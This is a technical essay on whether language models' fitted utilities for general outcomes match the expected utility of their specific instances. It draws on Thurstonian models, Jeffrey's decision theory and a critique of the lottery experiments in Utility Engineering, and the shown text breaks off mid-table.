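# Consistency between a language model's utility for a general outcome and for its specific instances

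## General outcomes, specific instances and fitted utilities

A utility scale assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists devised such scales for people. Researchers now also fit them to large language models by repeatedly asking a model which of two briefly described outcomes it prefers.

Many of these descriptions leave something open. "A person is harmed" is true of someone with a bruise and of someone who has died. A description of this kind, which leaves open which of several specific versions occurs, is a *general outcome*, and each specific version is an *instance* of it. Suppose, to keep things simple, that harm comes in only three forms, and that a model has these (imaginary) utilities for them:

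| Instance | Utility | Probability, given that a person is harmed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gets a bruise | −1 | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| A person breaks an arm | −4 | 0.25 | −1.00 |
| A person dies | −20 | 0.05 | −1.00 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | −2.70 |

The probabilities in the third column are the *weights*. The sum of the products, −2.7, is the expected utility of "a person is harmed", or the weighted average of its instances' utilities. Death is one case in twenty in this example but contributes as much to the total as the broken arms do.

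The general sentence, "A person is harmed", can also be included among the outcomes put to the model and given a fitted utility in the same way. That utility need not be −2.7, because the fit treats the sentence as one more piece of text and has no information that it covers the other three. The utility could be near −1 if the model mostly associates "harmed" with a minor injury, or −10 or lower if the worst possibility dominates.

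### How researchers turn choices into probabilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out the procedure that several later studies have adopted. They compiled 500 short outcomes and presented them to models in pairs. Each query is a *forced choice*, in which the model sees two outcomes, labelled A and B, and must reply with a single letter. The prompt introduces the options as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

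That wording matters for general outcomes because it instructs the model to treat each option as evidence about how things are, and to compare the situations the evidence suggests. On this reading, a model given the option "a person is harmed" should infer what sort of harm probably occurred.

It also leaves the model to fill in everything else. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their outcomes describe the world only in relation to a baseline that the prompt leaves unstated. They point out that a model that believed cancer had already been cured might assign a low utility to the observation that cancer has been cured. The problem is worse in the harm example. People come to harm every minute, so the observation that a person is harmed adds almost no information unless the model takes it to mean one person more than usual. Not all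 studies keep the phrase about implied states. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 144 teaching scenarios and asked simply which of two "states" the model would prefer.

A language model's answers are partly random, so one answer is weak evidence. For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, which means the model sampled from its probabilities for "A" and "B" instead of always giving the likelier letter. They then swapped the two options and asked ten more times. Their estimate of the probability that the model prefers an outcome is the share of the twenty answers that favour it. If a model picks the bruise over the broken arm in 18 of 20 answers, the estimate is 0.9.

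Each pair of outcomes is presented in both orders because models sometimes choose the same letter regardless of which outcome it labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference in a forced choice by always answering "A", and averaging over the two orders turns those answers into an even split. In support, they show that a utility scale fits the averaged data better than the unaveraged data. This is decent evidence, but it doesn't rule out that a preference for the letter sometimes outweighs a weak preference for the outcome, in which case the average would record a tie where a small difference exists.

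Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965, about 7 percent. They started with a random selection, fitted a first set of utilities, and then kept adding pairs whose fitted utilities were close together and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons. A fit can therefore place "a person is harmed" and "a person dies" on one scale even if nobody asked the model to choose between them. Each gets its position from comparisons with other outcomes, involving for example a kayak or a carbon tax. Autenrieth, with fewer scenarios, was able to query all 10,296 pairs, ten times each.

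### The Thurstonian model

The next step is to get from choice probabilities to utilities. The usual tool is a *Thurstonian model*, after L. L. Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgment in 1927. It treats the utility of an outcome as something that wavers. Each time a question comes up, outcome x draws a utility from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μx and standard deviation σx. Outcome y draws one from its own distribution, independently, and the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², and the probability that x wins is therefore

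P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z increases.

Let x be the bruise, with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.5, and y the broken arm, with mean −4 and standard deviation 2. The difference in means is 3, and dividing it by √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 gives 1.2. Φ(1.2) is about 0.885, so the formula predicts that the model will choose the bruise in roughly 18 of 20 answers.

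To fit the model, the researcher starts with the observed shares and has a computer adjust all the means and standard deviations until the predicted shares are as close as possible to the observed ones. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to estimate. An outcome's *fitted utility* is its estimated mean. Some simpler versions give all outcomes the same standard deviation. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that this is the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model.

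To check a fit, researchers hold back some of the pairs and count how often the fitted utilities predict the option that the model preferred. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, sets a threshold of 0.85 for this accuracy before using the utilities further. High accuracy suggests that a single ranking accounts for most of the choices, but it isn't evidence for or against consistency between general outcomes and their instances. A fit could predict every held-out choice correctly and still place "a person is harmed" at −15, or above the bruise, because the check doesn't compare a general outcome's utility with the average utility of its instances.

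The standard deviation measures how variable or uncertain the valuation of an option is (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). Even if this reflects the spread between bruises and deaths for "a person is harmed", the fitted utility need not be an average over those instances. A model might picture one instance at random each time, with the weights in the table, and judge only that instance. If it had to choose between "a person is harmed" and "a person sprains a wrist", and the sprain had a steady utility of −2, it would picture a bruise 70 percent of the time and choose the general outcome. That pair would push the fit to rank "a person is harmed" above the sprain, although its expected utility is lower, at −2.7. This happens because choice shares reflect how often an option wins, but hardly reflect how badly it loses on the few occasions when the model pictures a death.

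### What the numbers can and cannot express

The formula contains only a difference of means divided by a combination of standard deviations. Adding the same amount to every mean leaves the difference unchanged, and multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. These versions fit any set of choices equally well, so the fit determines the means only up to a shift and a common rescaling. Similarly, the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ in their zero point and the size of a degree.

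Adding 10 to each utility in the table and dividing by 4, for instance, moves the bruise to 2.25, the broken arm to 1.5 and the death to −2.5. If the standard deviations are also divided by 4, every predicted choice stays the same. (The fitted utilities of Mazeika and colleagues also lie roughly between −3 and 3.) The bruise now has a positive utility, but this doesn't mean that the model prefers a bruise to no injury. Similarly, the death's utility was 20 times the bruise's on the first scale, but that ratio depends on where zero is placed, so it doesn't mean that a death is twenty times as bad.

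Changing the scale preserves comparisons between differences. The gap between the bruise and the death is about 6.3 times the gap between the bruise and the broken arm on both scales. The expected utility changes by the same formula as the individual utilities. On the new scale it is 0.70 × 2.25 + 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 2.5 = 1.825, which equals (−2.7 + 10) / 4. So if the utility of the general sentence matches the average of its instances on one scale, it also does on the other.

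Utilities fitted only to pairwise comparisons have no meaningful zero point, so finding one takes a further measurement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a study of which interactions models rate as pleasant or unpleasant, places a zero point between good and bad experiences. Williams explains that the researchers could treat utilities as positive or negative only after using a technique to locate this absolute zero.

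A ranking of outcomes fixes only their order, and any set of numbers in that order represents it equally well. The Thurstonian fit derives the distances between utilities from how often the model chooses one outcome over another, assuming normal noise. Two outcomes are far apart if the model almost always chooses the same one. Classical decision theory instead derives distances from the gambles that an agent will accept. The two methods could agree for a given model, but they are not guaranteed to, and an average like −2.7 depends on the distances.

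### One set, many levels of detail

"General" and "specific" are relative terms. A broken arm is an instance of harm, but "a person breaks an arm" also covers a hairline fracture and a shattered elbow. A set's *granularity* is how finely it describes its outcomes, and the sets in use mix different levels. Mazeika and colleagues list "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation" among their examples. It matters little whether the kayak is new or leaky, but a careful evaluation of the asteroid impact might depend almost entirely on whether it kills a tenth of humanity or all of it.

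Other entries also vary in how specific they are. "You receive $10" leaves almost nothing open about the gift, while "A famous athlete sets a new world record" could be about any of several hundred people in dozens of sports. In one entry the model spends an hour on an essay about a named book by Hume, and in another global poverty falls by 10%, with no indication of where or how. The fit gives each entry one mean and one standard deviation, so any scale of this sort already mixes general outcomes with fairly specific ones. Whether an outcome keeps its place on the scale when neighbouring outcomes are made more or less specific is a separate question.

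### Explicit and implicit lotteries

Decision theorists usually treat an outcome that leaves some details unspecified as a *lottery*, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If a lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, outcome o₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected utility is p₁U(o₁) + p₂U(o₂) + …. An agent has what Mazeika and colleagues call the expected utility property if the utility it assigns to the lottery as a whole, U(L), equals that sum.

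An *explicit lottery* states its probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues call it a "standard lottery" and give the example of a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0. To test a model on this example, a researcher presents the lottery as a separate option and uses the model's choices to fit utilities for the lottery, $100 and $0. The researcher then compares the lottery's utility with the average of the other two.

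An *implicit lottery* is an uncertain outcome whose probabilities the model must supply from its own knowledge. *Utility Engineering* gives the example "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which covers a win by any of several possible candidates but doesn't list them or their probabilities. The researcher lacks this information too, and can't calculate an average utility for comparison until someone decides how likely each candidate is to win.

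The harm example can be written as an explicit or an implicit lottery. The explicit version gives a 70% chance that a person gets a bruise, a 25% chance that a person breaks an arm and a 5% chance that a person dies, and a model could value it by doing arithmetic on those figures. The implicit version, "A person is harmed", has the same content if the weights in the table are right, but it gives no figures, so a model would have to recall how common the various injuries are and apply that knowledge. Unlike the election, whose winner nobody knows yet, the harm has already occurred and is only incompletely described. Mazeika and colleagues tested both kinds of lottery, and their results on the implicit kind are the main evidence for the view that models value a general outcome as an expectation over its instances.

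## The averaging condition and what choices can reveal about it

Whether a model values "a person is harmed" as an expectation over its instances comes down to one equation. Let C be a general outcome and c₁, c₂, …, cₙ its instances. The *averaging condition* requires that

U(C) = Σ P(cᵢ given C) U(cᵢ)

where Σ means adding up over all the instances. The right-hand side is the calculation that produced −2.7 in the harm example. The left-hand side is the utility of the general sentence, which a researcher fits separately. The condition holds if the two numbers agree.

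The instances have to be exclusive, meaning that no two can be true together, and exhaustive, meaning that one of them is true whenever C is. If the list for "a person is harmed" contained both "a person breaks an arm" and "a person breaks a bone", the sum would count broken arms twice. If the list left out burns, the weights would add up to less than 1 and the sum would ignore how bad burns are. Adding the instance "a person is harmed in some other way" fixes this.

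### Jeffrey's theory

The condition comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Most decision theories start with the utilities of final results, such as sums of money, and use them to calculate the utility of a gamble. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey instead assigned utility, which he called desirability, to propositions. A proposition such as "tomorrow is sunny" has both a probability and a utility, which measures how welcome the news would be. Jeffrey points out later in the book that someone can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that they can't affect the weather. His theory therefore suits the prompts in *Utility Engineering*, which present each outcome as an observation about the world, not as something the model could bring about.

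For two propositions A and B that can't both be true, Jeffrey's formula is

U(A or B) = [P(A) U(A) + P(B) U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Dividing by P(A) + P(B) turns the two probabilities into weights that sum to 1, so the formula is the averaging condition for a general outcome with two instances. Jeffrey made it the *desirability axiom* of his theory.

Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, cloudy but dry, or sunny, and an agent assigns these outcomes the probabilities and utilities in the first three rows below. The formula gives the other three rows.

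| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cloudy | 0.3 | 1 |
| Sunny | 0.2 | 3 |
| Not sunny (rainy or cloudy) | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Dry (cloudy or sunny) | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Rainy or sunny | 0.7 | 0.857 |

"Not sunny", for example, has a utility of (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1) / 0.8 = 0.375. The utility of a general outcome therefore depends on beliefs as well as tastes. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, notes that if you prefer A to B and learn that A is more likely than B, "A or B" becomes more desirable. Two models could assign the same utility to each kind of weather but different utilities to "not sunny", because one assigns rain a higher probability.

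In this theory, an outcome keeps its own probability when "or" joins it to another. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, contrasts this with theories that combine outcomes into gambles, which give them artificial probabilities. One such gamble might be fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin toss can determine the weather. Explicit lotteries are artificial in the same way when they assign events chances that the events don't really have. An implicit lottery such as "not sunny" leaves the agent's actual beliefs unchanged.

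### The same answer at any level of detail

The sentence "there is weather of some sort tomorrow" covers all three kinds. Averaging over them gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9. Coarser divisions give the same result. Dividing into "not sunny" and "sunny" gives 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9, and dividing into "rainy" and "dry" gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9.

Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change the average either. Suppose rain is either drizzle, with utility 0.5, or a downpour, with utility −2, and four rainy days in five are drizzly. Rain then has utility 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0, as before. Drizzle has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a downpour 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the average over the four kinds of weather is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.9.

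This works for any outcome because conditional probabilities multiply. If cᵢⱼ is the j-th version of instance cᵢ, then P(cᵢⱼ given C) = P(cᵢ given C) × P(cᵢⱼ given cᵢ). Replacing each U(cᵢ) with the average utility of its versions therefore gives the average over all the finest versions, whichever intermediate groups are used.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property *partition invariance* and argues that any reasonable theory of rational choice must have it, because the decisions people face always leave some details open. Leonard Savage's rival theory lacks this property. Its equation is guaranteed to give correct values only if the outcomes specify everything the agent cares about.

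Broome doubts that such final outcomes exist, though he allows that complete possible worlds, which leave nothing open, could be an exception. Savage had used "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of a final outcome. Broome replies that the swimmer might get cramp and then might drown, so the swim's utility already depends on how likely these are. Likewise, the utility of −4 for "a person breaks an arm" can itself be an average over hairline fractures and shattered elbows, and a researcher can use the outcome as an instance of harm without listing them. The catch-all "harmed in some other way" is legitimate for the same reason.

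### Testing a single general outcome

A researcher may have fitted utilities for a general outcome and all its instances without knowing the weights, as is usual with an implicit lottery. The researcher can still check whether the general outcome is worth no more than its best instance and no less than its worst. This *range condition* follows from the averaging condition. Jeffrey's *Decision* proves it for two instances in one line. With w as the weight of A, U(A or B) = w U(A) + (1 − w) U(B), which can't lie outside the interval from U(A) to U(B). Bradley's *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006) treats the range condition as the more basic principle underlying both Savage's and Jeffrey's theories. He justifies the condition on the grounds that a prospect will at worst come true in the least preferred way and at best in the most preferred.

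For a single general outcome, the only thing we can test is whether its utility lies between those of its worst and best instances, because any value in that range is the correct average for some set of weights. Suppose "a person is harmed" has a fitted utility of −10, while a bruise has −1, a broken arm −4 and a death −20. Weights of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45 give exactly −10, and so do weights of 10/19 for the bruise, 9/19 for the death and zero for the broken arm. A model with either set of weights would believe that nearly half of the people who come to harm die of it, which is bizarre but consistent with the utilities. A value of −0.5 or −25 for the general outcome would fail the test, since no weights could produce it.

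The range condition is easy to satisfy. A model that gave every general outcome the utility of its worst instance would put "a person is harmed" at −20 and pass. A model that considered only the most common instance would put it at −1 and also pass. Failing the range condition is evidence against averaging, whatever the weights are, but passing it does little to distinguish averaging from other rules.

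A tempting extra test is invalid. It seems that an agent who prefers A to B should also prefer the absence of B to the absence of A. Jeffrey's counterexample is "death before dishonor", where A is being dead tomorrow and B is being dishonoured today. He gives the four combinations these probabilities and utilities:

| | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dead and dishonoured | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
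| Alive and dishonoured | 0.01 | −100 |
| Alive, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 10 |

The agent prefers death (utility 0.5) to dishonour (−2.9), but it also prefers "not dead" (6.8) to "not dishonoured" (5.5). The second preference arises because being alive almost always means being alive with honour, while being free of dishonour leaves an even chance of being dead. Both preferences follow from correct averaging, so a researcher would be wrong to treat the pattern as an inconsistency in a model.

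### Testing overlapping general outcomes

A stronger test becomes available when several general outcomes share instances. Start with the desirability axiom for two exclusive instances a and b, and multiply both sides by P(a) + P(b):

[P(a) + P(b)] × U(a or b) = P(a) U(a) + P(b) U(b)

Collecting the terms in P(a) on one side and those in P(b) on the other gives

P(a) × [U(a or b) − U(a)] = P(b) × [U(b) − U(a or b)]

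and therefore

P(a) / P(b) = [U(b) − U(a or b)] / [U(a or b) − U(a)]

The averaging condition follows the law of the lever. Two weights balance on a seesaw when weight times distance from the pivot is equal on both sides, so the heavier one sits closer. Here the pivot is the general outcome's utility, and its position between the utilities of the two instances gives the odds of a to b.

On the weather scale, "not sunny" is at 0.375, between rainy at 0 and cloudy at 1. The odds of rainy to cloudy are (1 − 0.375) / (0.375 − 0) = 5/3, which matches 0.5 / 0.3. One pair can't fail this calculation as long as its value is in range, because any positive odds are possible. With three pairs, however, the odds must fit together. Multiplying the odds a:b, b:c and c:a gives

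[P(a) / P(b)] × [P(b) / P(c)] × [P(c) / P(a)] = 1

since every probability appears once above the line and once below. This is the *odds-product test*, and it uses only utilities:

| Pair | Utility of the pair | Odds | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy or cloudy | 0.375 | rainy : cloudy | (1 − 0.375) / (0.375 − 0) | 1.667 |
| Cloudy or sunny | 1.8 | cloudy : sunny | (3 − 1.8) / (1.8 − 1) | 1.5 |
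| Rainy or sunny | 0.857 | sunny : rainy | (0 − 0.857) / (0.857 − 3) | 0.4 |

The product is 1.667 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1, as it should be.

If the value of "rainy or sunny" drops from 0.857 to 0.6 and the other values stay the same, it still meets the range condition because it is between 0 and 3. But the odds of sunny to rainy become 0.6 / 2.4 = 0.25, and the product falls to 0.625. The first two pairs imply that rain is 1.667 × 1.5 = 2.5 times as likely as sun, while the third implies that it is 4 times as likely, so no single set of probabilities produces all three values.

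This works only if some of the general outcomes partly overlap. "Rainy or cloudy" and "some sort of weather" are nested. The utility of the first fixes the odds of rain to cloud, and the utility of the second then fixes the odds of those two together to sun, so no equation is left to test the averaging condition. The same is true of a hierarchy in which injuries divide into fractures and burns, and fractures into arms and legs. A researcher without the weights can only check the range condition at each branching. Three instances have two free weights, because the third follows from the others, but they form four general outcomes (three pairs and the whole), which leaves two equations for testing. Four instances have three free weights and form eleven general outcomes, which leaves eight.

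The descriptions also don't need to contain the word "or". Suppose the winner of the 2028 U.S. presidential election will be a Democrat or a Republican, and a man or a woman. This gives four instances, such as "a Democratic woman wins", and four general outcomes, which are "a Democrat wins", "a Republican wins", "a woman wins" and "a man wins". Each general outcome covers two instances and overlaps with two of the others. "A Democrat wins" gives the odds of a Democratic woman to a Democratic man, and "a man wins" gives the odds of a Democratic man to a Republican man. The other two outcomes complete the loop, and the product of the four odds must again be 1.

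The test is sensitive to noise because the odds are ratios of differences, which small errors can change a lot. If an error of 0.1 put "not sunny" at 0.475 or 0.275 instead of 0.375, the product for a perfectly consistent agent would be about 0.66 or 1.58. A product of 0.625 is therefore evidence of inconsistency only if the researcher knows the utilities to within less than 0.1. The test also can't determine the odds when two instances have the same utility, because their pair must then have that utility too and the formula becomes 0/0.

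Passing the test shows that some fixed set of weights fits the utilities, but those weights need not match the agent's beliefs. An agent that ignored probability and valued each pair at the midpoint of its instances would still pass, because its odds would be 1 every time and their product would be 1. Comparing the weights with the agent's beliefs requires eliciting its probabilities separately.

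### Which changes of scale preserve the condition

A Thurstonian fit determines utilities only up to a shift and a stretch, so every utility U can be replaced by kU + m, with k positive. The averaging condition still holds after this change, as it did in the harm example, because the weights sum to 1. The odds also stay the same, because m cancels in each difference and k cancels in the ratio. Jeffrey usually assigns utility 0 to any proposition that is certain to be true, and Bradley adopts this convention as an axiom. Following it here would mean subtracting 0.9 from every utility on the weather scale, which would not change the odds.

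Curved transformations can break the averaging condition. Squaring the weather utilities preserves their order, since none is negative, but stretches the upper end of the scale more than the lower. Rainy, cloudy and sunny become 0, 1 and 9, and "not sunny" becomes about 0.141. With the original weights, the average for "not sunny" is still 0.375, so the condition fails. The odds-product test also fails, with odds of about 6.11, 2.57 and 0.089 and a product of about 1.40. Only shifts and stretches preserve the averaging condition for every possible set of utilities and fixed weights. The tests therefore depend on whether the fitted scale has the right curvature, which good predictions of pairwise choices don't guarantee.

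Someone who knows only the order of the outcomes can therefore test much less. Lowering "rainy or sunny" to 0.6 broke the odds-product test but left that outcome above "not sunny" and below "cloudy", so the same ranking is compatible with both passing and failing. For three instances and their pairs, any ranking without ties that meets the range condition agrees with some set of utilities and weights. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that comparing averages of purely ordinal utilities makes no sense, because changing the numbers without changing their order can reverse the comparison.

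Rankings of larger sets can fail in one further way. Suppose the weather instances also include drizzle and storms, and an agent likes sun best, then cloud, then drizzle, then storms. If it prefers "drizzle or sun" to "cloud or sun", drizzle must be less probable than cloud, which makes sun more likely given "drizzle or sun" than given "cloud or sun". If it also prefers "drizzle or storm" to "cloud or storm", drizzle must be *more* probable than cloud, which makes a storm less likely given "drizzle or storm" than given "cloud or storm". Each preference is compatible with the range condition, but no probabilities fit both.

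Jeffrey's theory excludes conflicts of this kind with an axiom called Impartiality, which applies when the agent is indifferent between two exclusive outcomes. Broome explains it as a test of whether the two are equally probable. They pass if the agent is still indifferent after each is joined to a third outcome that is better or worse than both, and the axiom requires the same result for every such third outcome. Jeffrey conceded that "the axiom is there because we need it" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Ethan Bolker proved that a ranking that satisfies Impartiality, the range condition and some further requirements always has utilities and probabilities that satisfy Jeffrey's equation. One of those requirements is that every outcome can be divided into finer ones without end, so the theorem can't be applied directly to a list of 500 sentences.

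Even that ideal ranking would usually leave the weights undetermined. Joyce sets out a result of Bolker's by which certain curved rescalings preserve averaging as long as the probabilities change to compensate. On the weather scale, one of these replaces each utility U with 2U / (1 + U) and multiplies each probability by 1 + U before scaling the three to sum to 1:

| | Old utility | New utility | Old probability | New probability |
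|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Cloudy | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Sunny | 3 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

"Not sunny" moves from 0.375 to 0.545, which is its correct average under the new probabilities. The three odds become 0.833, 0.75 and 1.6, and their product is still 1. Both versions rank every outcome identically, but the most probable weather is rain in one and sun in the other. The odds-product test can't detect this kind of curvature, so a researcher who wants to rule it out needs evidence about the probabilities from outside the utilities.

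## The view that models value a general outcome as an expectation

Suppose a model's fitted utility for "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" matches the weighted average of its utilities for wins by the individual candidates. A natural explanation is that the model combines its knowledge of the election with its preferences among the candidates. Mazeika and colleagues report roughly this kind of match and conclude that larger models behave more like expected-utility maximisers.

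### The implicit-lottery experiment

Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utility of each implicit lottery with the expected utility of its instances. They calculated each model's mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the two numbers, and plotted it against the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects that serves as a rough measure of general capability.

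The correlation was −0.676, so models with higher scores tended to have smaller errors. Because the descriptions state no probabilities, Mazeika and colleagues infer that the models take the underlying events into account when they value the general outcome.

The correlation was stronger for explicit lotteries, at −87.4%. Based on the squared correlations, MMLU score accounts for about 76 percent of the variation in error between models for explicit lotteries and about 46 percent for implicit ones. But the errors seem to be no larger for implicit lotteries, since the error axis is marked from 0.2 to 0.9 in the implicit plot and from 0.3 to 1.0 in the explicit one. This is odd if models calculate expectations in both cases, because an implicit lottery also requires them to estimate the probabilities.

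An error of 0.2 on a scale from roughly −3 to 3 can still change an outcome's rank. If the utilities of 500 outcomes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.2 would move an outcome from the middle of the ranking past about 40 others, and an error of 0.9 would move it past about 160. Mazeika and colleagues describe the match in the election example as "roughly equal", which could be a fair description of the best models but not of the weakest.

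Mazeika and colleagues report using 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, but the appendix to the NeurIPS version lists 33 that they used for "most experiments". The 33 include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several generations of Llama and Qwen. If the plots cover 23 models and each counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to −0.37 for the implicit correlation and from about −0.95 to −0.72 for the explicit correlation. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since models from one family share training data and methods.

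The more serious gap is that the NeurIPS version, appendices included, doesn't state how many implicit lotteries there were, which instances each one had or where the probabilities came from. The main text of the February 2025 version doesn't either. Both give one example, the Democratic win, without naming the candidates. Readers of the paper therefore can't tell whether the trend rests on five lotteries or five hundred, or whether most of them concern elections, and they can't judge the probabilities. Anyone who wants these details would have to look for them in the public code repository that Mazeika and colleagues link to.

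### Support from sequences of events

A related experiment in *Utility Engineering* adds some support and includes a control that the lottery experiment seems to lack. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. In one, Bob either works hard to get a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of a promotion with a higher salary and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

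"Bob works hard to get a promotion" doesn't specify how things turn out, much as "a person is harmed" doesn't specify the injury. Mazeika and colleagues looked for the values of the two endings that best fit all four utilities, assuming each starting situation is worth the expected value of its endings. The error of the best fit fell as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −55.6%.

The control used unrealistic probabilities in place of the realistic ones, such as a lower chance of promotion for working hard. The errors were much higher, and they no longer fell as MMLU score rose (the correlation was 13.4%). So the fit depends on the probabilities, at least to the extent that realistic ones do better than unrealistic ones.

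This is weaker evidence for averaging than it looks. A model could assign high utility to hard work and promotions, and low utility to burnout and idleness, without estimating any probabilities. Its utilities would still fit an average better when the assumed probabilities make promotion more likely after hard work than when they make it less likely. To show that the sizes of the probabilities matter, one would have to compare 70% with, say, 55% or 90%, and check whether the error is lowest near the realistic figure. Hard work may also have value apart from what it leads to, which has no counterpart in the relation between a general outcome and its instances.

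### How the error could be small without averaging

The election is a poor test case if the candidates have similar utilities. If a model assigns 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to wins by three Democrats, every weighted average lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so any party utility in that range is within 0.4 of the correct average. A model could produce a utility in that range by responding mainly to the word "Democrat" in the general description and to each candidate's party in the specific ones.

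There is some indirect evidence that models place politicians of the same party close together. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. In a separate analysis of U.S. policy proposals, a single left–right dimension accounted for 74 percent of the variation among politicians and models. These results concern what politicians would prefer, and a model may still value two like-minded candidates' wins differently. But if its preferences among winners depend mostly on policy, it will value those wins similarly.

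The table compares the election with a second general outcome, "A patient completes a course of treatment", whose instances differ more in utility. The patient is cured (2.5), is no better (0) or dies (−2.5). In both cases, the probabilities from best to worst instance are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the correct averages are 1.10 for the election and 1.25 for the treatment. Suppose the fitted utilities of the two general outcomes are 1.15 and 1.20.

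| Measure | A Democrat wins | A patient completes treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Error with the correct probabilities | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error with equal probabilities | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| Error with the best and worst instances' probabilities swapped | 0.25 | 2.45 |
| Error with the correct probabilities, divided by the range of the instances | 0.125 | 0.01 |

The raw error is the same for the treatment and the election, but only the treatment result is good evidence of averaging. In the election, even swapping the probabilities gives an error of only 0.25, near the bottom of the range in the published plot.

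Equal weights are the easiest control to run. If they produce errors as small as the estimated probabilities do, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses probabilities. The same is true of any other simple rule, such as taking the utility of the most likely instance.

Another control shuffles the instances between general outcomes, so that the utility of "a Democrat wins" is compared with the average for some other general outcome, picked at random. The error should rise sharply, but this shows only that a general outcome's utility is closer to the average for its own instances than to the average for unrelated ones. A model that responded to the topic alone would give the same result. A stricter version keeps each set of instances together and shuffles the probabilities within it, as in the third row of the table.

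Dividing the error by the range of the instances makes scores comparable between narrow and wide lotteries. As a benchmark, a general outcome placed at random between its worst and best instances would have an average score of about 0.31 in both examples. The election's score of 0.125 is better, but one such result is weak evidence because a measurement error of 0.1 in the party's utility could move the score by 0.25. The controls therefore need lotteries whose instances differ in utility by much more than the error in the fitted utilities.

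Narrow lotteries would also explain why the implicit errors are no larger than the explicit ones. If the implicit lotteries were mostly elections with similar candidates, while the explicit ones mixed very different outcomes, a model could be much worse at valuing implicit lotteries and still make smaller errors on them. Checking this would require the list of instances, which is unpublished.

None of this explains why the error falls as MMLU scores rise, since similar candidates would keep the error small for weak models too. Noise might explain the trend, because capable models give more consistent answers, which makes all their fitted utilities more reliable. In the same set of experiments, MMLU score had a correlation of 75.6% with the fit's accuracy on held-out choices and 87.3% with the average confidence of the choices. GPT-4o's fit predicted 92.0% of held-out choices, compared with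 50.3% for a simulated model that picked letters at random.

Suppose two models both value a general outcome at exactly the average of its three equally likely instances, but the fitted utilities have a standard error of 0.4 for one model and 0.2 for the other. Their mean absolute errors would be about 0.37 and 0.18, even though both models value general outcomes in the same way. A researcher could check for this effect of noise by dividing each model's answers into two halves, fitting utilities to each half and measuring how much the two fits disagree. Only error beyond this disagreement is evidence against averaging, and that excess would have to fall with model size to show that larger models are better at it.

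### Averaging or imagining one instance

A model could pass all these controls without averaging. For each question, it might sample one instance with the right probabilities and evaluate only that instance. As in the harm example, this can lead the model to rank a general outcome incorrectly against an alternative.

Suppose a general outcome has two equally likely instances, with utilities −2 and 2, the rival's utility is 1, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1. An averaging model compares 0 with 1 and chooses the general outcome with probability Φ(−1), or about 16 percent. A model that imagines one instance compares −2 with 1 half the time and 2 with 1 the other half, so it chooses the general outcome with probability ½Φ(−3) + ½Φ(1), or about 42 percent.

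One comparison can't distinguish the two, since an averaging model that valued the general outcome at 0.8 would also choose it 42 percent of the time. It takes several rivals:

| Rival's utility | Averaging | Imagining one instance | One wide bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99.9% | 92% | 91% |
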